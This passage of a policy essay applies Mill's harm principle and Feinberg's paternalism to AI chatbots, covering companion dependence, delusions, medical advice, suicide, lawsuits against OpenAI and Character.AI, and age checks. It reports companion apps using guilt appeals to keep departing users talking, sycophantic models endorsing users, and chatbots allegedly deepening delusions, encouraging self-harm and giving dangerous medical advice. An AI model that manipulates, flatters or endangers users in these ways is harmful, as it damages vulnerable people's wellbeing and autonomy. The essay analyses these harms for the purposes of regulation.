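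A stronger argument is that democracy lets people correct mistakes. Voters don't have to understand how they are losing influence, as long as they notice that life is getting worse and remove the government while they still can. Political scientists have found that governments that live on oil money instead of taxes tend to be less democratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country with strong institutions may similarly remain democratic when AI wealth arrives, though Norway's government still needs its people in ways that a fully automated state would not.

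Classical liberals don't agree that a state with fewer people doing its work would be bad. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" and suggests that AI may one day perform enough of its core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. He finds this intriguing as a classical liberal but says in another passage, which Compact quotes, that he finds it frightening as a conservative.

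Mill had a more hopeful argument against an overbearing state. He ends *On Liberty* by warning that a government that keeps its people small and docile will find that "with small men no great thing can really be accomplished". He thought that even a selfish state would eventually suffer for crushing its citizens, because it needed their energy and talent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which the state no longer needs its citizens' energy and talent, and so could crush them without harming itself.

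The most promising liberal response is to limit what governments may do with AI. The harm principle restricts society's power over individuals, and governments have no similar right to be free from their citizens' control. A constitution could therefore require human juries, or human soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders, without anyone first showing that automation had harmed somebody. Classical liberals can support such limits on much weaker evidence than they would need to stop a private company from replacing its staff. However, a state that keeps soldiers and officials it doesn't strictly need will spend more, and may fall behind a rival that has replaced its own.

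## Risks that adults accept for themselves, and children

Suppose a man spends every evening talking to an AI companion and gradually loses touch with his friends. They may miss him, but he had no duty to keep seeing them. The harm principle doesn't let the state stop him for his own good, even if he would plainly be happier without the app. His evenings are self-regarding conduct, which directly affects only the person doing it, or others who freely consent. But the principle doesn't protect him if he neglects his duties to other people. If he stopped supporting his children, Mill would let the state force him to support them, whatever had distracted him.

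### The unsafe bridge and the gambling house

Mill imagines an official who sees a man about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only dangerous, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The official may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from thinking properly.

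Most people who use chatbots come to no harm, so an adult who wants to use one should usually be warned but not stopped. Mill's exceptions for children and people who can't think clearly are harder to apply here than at the bridge, because the official could see that a traveller was eight years old or raving, while a chatbot company sees only text. A conversation that runs until four in the morning may also produce the absorption Mill had in mind, so a user who was thinking clearly at the start may not be by the end.

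Mill was less sure about people who earn a living from other people's risks. He thought that anyone free to gamble must also be free to take a friend's advice to gamble, but the keeper of a gambling house profits from the advice. Mill considered the argument that making a business of something can't turn it into a crime. He also considered the opposing argument, that society loses nothing by keeping gamblers away from people who are paid to tempt them. He found "considerable force" in the second argument, but wouldn't say whether it justified punishing the keeper while the gambler went free.

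Mill is firmer about people who sell alcohol. He thinks the state can't ban them, because moderate drinkers need them. But their interest in encouraging drunkenness is "a real evil", which justifies "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees" that would otherwise violate liberty. A company whose companion app earns more the longer users talk has a similar interest. The argument is weaker against a chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee, since the company pays for the computing power each extra message uses, although a company that wants to impress investors may still value heavy use.

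### Choices that are voluntary enough

As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice for that adult's own good. He accepted soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not really theirs. A choice may not really be a person's own if somebody forced it, if it rests on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, or if the person made it hastily or when too emotional to think clearly.

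The more serious and permanent the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A person can pick a bad film on a chatbot's advice without thinking about it at all, but someone who stops taking heart medicine on its advice should understand what may happen. Later regret doesn't count against a choice. Feinberg would let a young man smoke even if most older smokers wish they had never started, so he would also let a young man spend ten years with an AI girlfriend.

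Arneson thinks this rule is too absolute, because a tiny interference can sometimes do enormous good. His example is compulsory seat belts. His reasoning would also allow a law requiring a chatbot to interrupt a five-hour conversation with a reminder to take a break, even if the user had freely chosen to continue. Feinberg could probably accept the reminder too, but for a different reason, which is that a short pause helps establish whether the user really wants to go on.

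### Emotional dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether each person typed or spoke to it and what kind of subject they discussed. At the end, people who had used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is worse than not using one.

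Shorter experiments have had more favourable results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Their longest experiment lasted a week, which is too short to reveal a slow withdrawal from friends. A ban that protected the minority of users who become dependent would take this relief away from everyone else.

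In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and his colleagues also studied how six popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In more than a third of the 1,200 goodbyes they examined, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. When the researchers tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults, the most effective produced up to 14 times as much further conversation. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

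The experiments found only a few extra minutes of chat and didn't follow anyone for long enough to detect addiction. Still, they are the best evidence that Mill's worry about sellers of drink applies to AI companions. A rule against such replies would restrict only how sellers keep adults talking, and would leave adults free to talk for as long as they like.

### Delusions

A deluded user falls under Mill's exception for the delirious. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A warning at sign-up would do little to protect a user whose later delusions make him distrust it.

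Nobody can identify all such users in advance. In a letter to AI companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, state attorneys general wrote that flattering and delusional replies had also hurt people "without prior vulnerabilities". If that is right, some users are competent adults when they open the app and lose their judgment while using it. The letter relies on reported incidents, which can't show whether the chatbot caused the illness or the illness caused the long conversations.

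Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) looked for such cases in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use* reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. But the records can't show that those patients would have stayed well without chatbots.

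OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week. Psychosis and mania are not rare, so many of these people would have been ill anyway. The estimate is more useful as evidence that OpenAI can detect many of the conversations that show these signs, and so could respond to them differently, than as a measure of harm.

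One likely cause is that chatbots tend to agree with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, an agreeable chatbot made participants more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. The study suggests that users can't easily recognise flattery as a defect and that companies may lose customers by removing it, but it didn't test whether flattery causes delusions.

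Some delusions endanger other people too. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the allegation in his estate's lawsuit that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge let the suit continue in April 2026. Adams had accepted no risk, so the ordinary harm principle applies to her death whether or not her son consented to the risks he took.

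### Medical advice and suicide

Bad medical advice is the simplest case, because the patient has made a factual mistake. Someone who wants to get well and follows a dangerous treatment plan is like the traveller who doesn't want to fall into the river. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

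In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots help people with medical questions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of imaginary patients and asked what was wrong and where each patient should go for help. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, which was no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Users left out important symptoms, and the models' answers often mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

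These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. People may also take more care over their own symptoms than over a stranger's. The result supports warnings, and it also supports testing with real users before a company advertises medical help. It doesn't support a ban on medical answers, which would deny them to people who can't afford a doctor.

Suicide is the most serious and least reversible harm, so on Feinberg's scale the choice would have to be exceptionally voluntary for others to respect it. Most suicidal people probably don't meet that standard. In 1978 Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. A terminally ill adult who has thought about death for months is different, and some liberals would defend that person's right to a doctor's help in dying.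 But a chatbot can't examine anyone or speak to the family, so it has no reliable way to tell such a person from someone in a temporary crisis.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule that made chatbots offer these users a crisis line and refuse to help them plan would impose very little on an adult who was only researching a novel. The burden would be greater if the law made companies call the police, since some people would then stop confiding in anyone.

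Chatbots may also help people in distress. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a chatbot built for therapy or went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among those with the chatbot, much more than among those on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised companion apps.

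### The lawsuits

Raine v. OpenAI was the first suit to blame the company for a death. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, says that 16-year-old Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged his dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued that August. A California court later joined their case with others, many of them about GPT-4o, a model that plaintiffs say was designed to be too agreeable.

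Rules for children would not have covered most of the deaths in the early ChatGPT lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose families were suing over their deaths. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April.

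OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would free the company from strict product liability and require the families to prove it was careless. The families call ChatGPT a defective product and say that OpenAI chose emotional intimacy over safety. In either case, the families must also prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person had other troubles. The families chose the worst conversations for their complaints, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often such conversations occur.

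Character.AI, which makes customisable chatbot characters, has also faced suits over the deaths of minors. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, accusing the company of leading children to self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). By October the company was bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Anyone its product has injured may now have to compete with its other creditors.

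Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they had hidden ChatGPT's dangers. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

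OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants the states to make policy for the whole industry rather than for one company. By OpenAI's figures, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), though a few could still spend five hours. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, after most or all of the events in the complaints. But in October the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the protections didn't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

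From a liberal point of view, the states' best argument is that OpenAI deceived users. Mill protects consent only if it is "undeceived", so a user who relied on a false promise of safety never accepted the real risk. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. The deception argument easily justifies penalties for lying, but it may not justify an order that made ChatGPT colder towards every adult, because that would also bind people who know the risks and like it as it is. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for subscribers within days.

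### What the law may require for adults

The table applies Mill's test to the main proposals, assuming that each works.

| Measure | For adults | For children |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine, and what dangers the company knows of | Justified | Justified |
| Liability for defects the user didn't know about | Justified | Justified |
| Break reminders | Justified if users can switch them off | Justified without that option |
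| Offering help to a user who seems suicidal or deluded | Justified | Justified, and the company may alert parents |
| Banning guilt appeals when users try to leave | Probably justified | Justified |
| Daily time limits | Not justified | Justified |
| Banning AI companions | Not justified | Depends on the evidence of harm |

Disclosure has to be specific to be useful. A user with bipolar disorder learns nothing about delusions from the warning "AI can make mistakes." A company could say that long conversations have sometimes made delusions worse. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 243, has required companies to disclose that their companion chatbots are artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. It also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue.

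Liability fits the harm principle because adults can accept only the risks they know about. If a company clearly warns that its AI companion may become hard to give up, a user who ignores the warning has a weak claim for the time they lost. The user has a much stronger claim if the company's own tests had linked a new feature to suicidal thoughts and the company didn't disclose it.

Guilt appeals are the closest of these cases to Mill's gambling house. A strict follower of Feinberg could say that an adult who gives in to an obvious plea has still chosen to stay. But Mill thought that drink sellers' interest in excess drinking was enough to justify restrictions on them. A ban on AI companions, by contrast, would treat adult users as children, as would a tax meant only to make the companions unaffordable.

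### Children and age checks

Mill's principle never applied to children, so the state may restrict a child's use of a chatbot for the child's own good. It still has to show that the restriction helps. There is less evidence for children than for adults, because most experiments recruited only adults. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Such a survey can show how many children are exposed to a risk, but not how many have been harmed.

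When a companion service knows that a user is a child, SB 243 requires it to remind the child every three hours to take a break and that the conversation is with a machine. The service must also take measures to keep sexual images from the child. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A complete ban might protect an isolated teenager from dependence, or it might take away the only place where he talks about his troubles. A legislature could reasonably begin with the milder rules and pay for trials with teenagers before deciding whether to ban these conversations.

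All these rules depend on knowing who is a child. OpenAI uses software to predict users' ages and puts anyone whose age is uncertain into the more protective version, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). Adults can correct a mistake with a selfie or an identity document. If a chatbot had 100 million adult users and the software mistook 2% of them for children, two million adults would have to prove their age or accept a child's version.

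People who prove their age risk their privacy. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which users had sent in to challenge decisions about their age. A leak from a chatbot company could be worse if it connected a name with years of questions about sex, illness or suicide.

Another California law, passed in 2025, is less intrusive. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the device sends apps only the user's age range. No adult has to show a document, but a teenager who sets up their own phone can lie. That trade-off may be acceptable for a homework assistant but poor for an app that offers sexual role-play.

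Companies can also avoid some age checks by giving adults and children the same protections. If a chatbot offers a crisis line to every suicidal user, adults lose almost nothing and the company doesn't need to know which users are children. A company needs proof of age only for features that adults may reasonably want and children shouldn't have.
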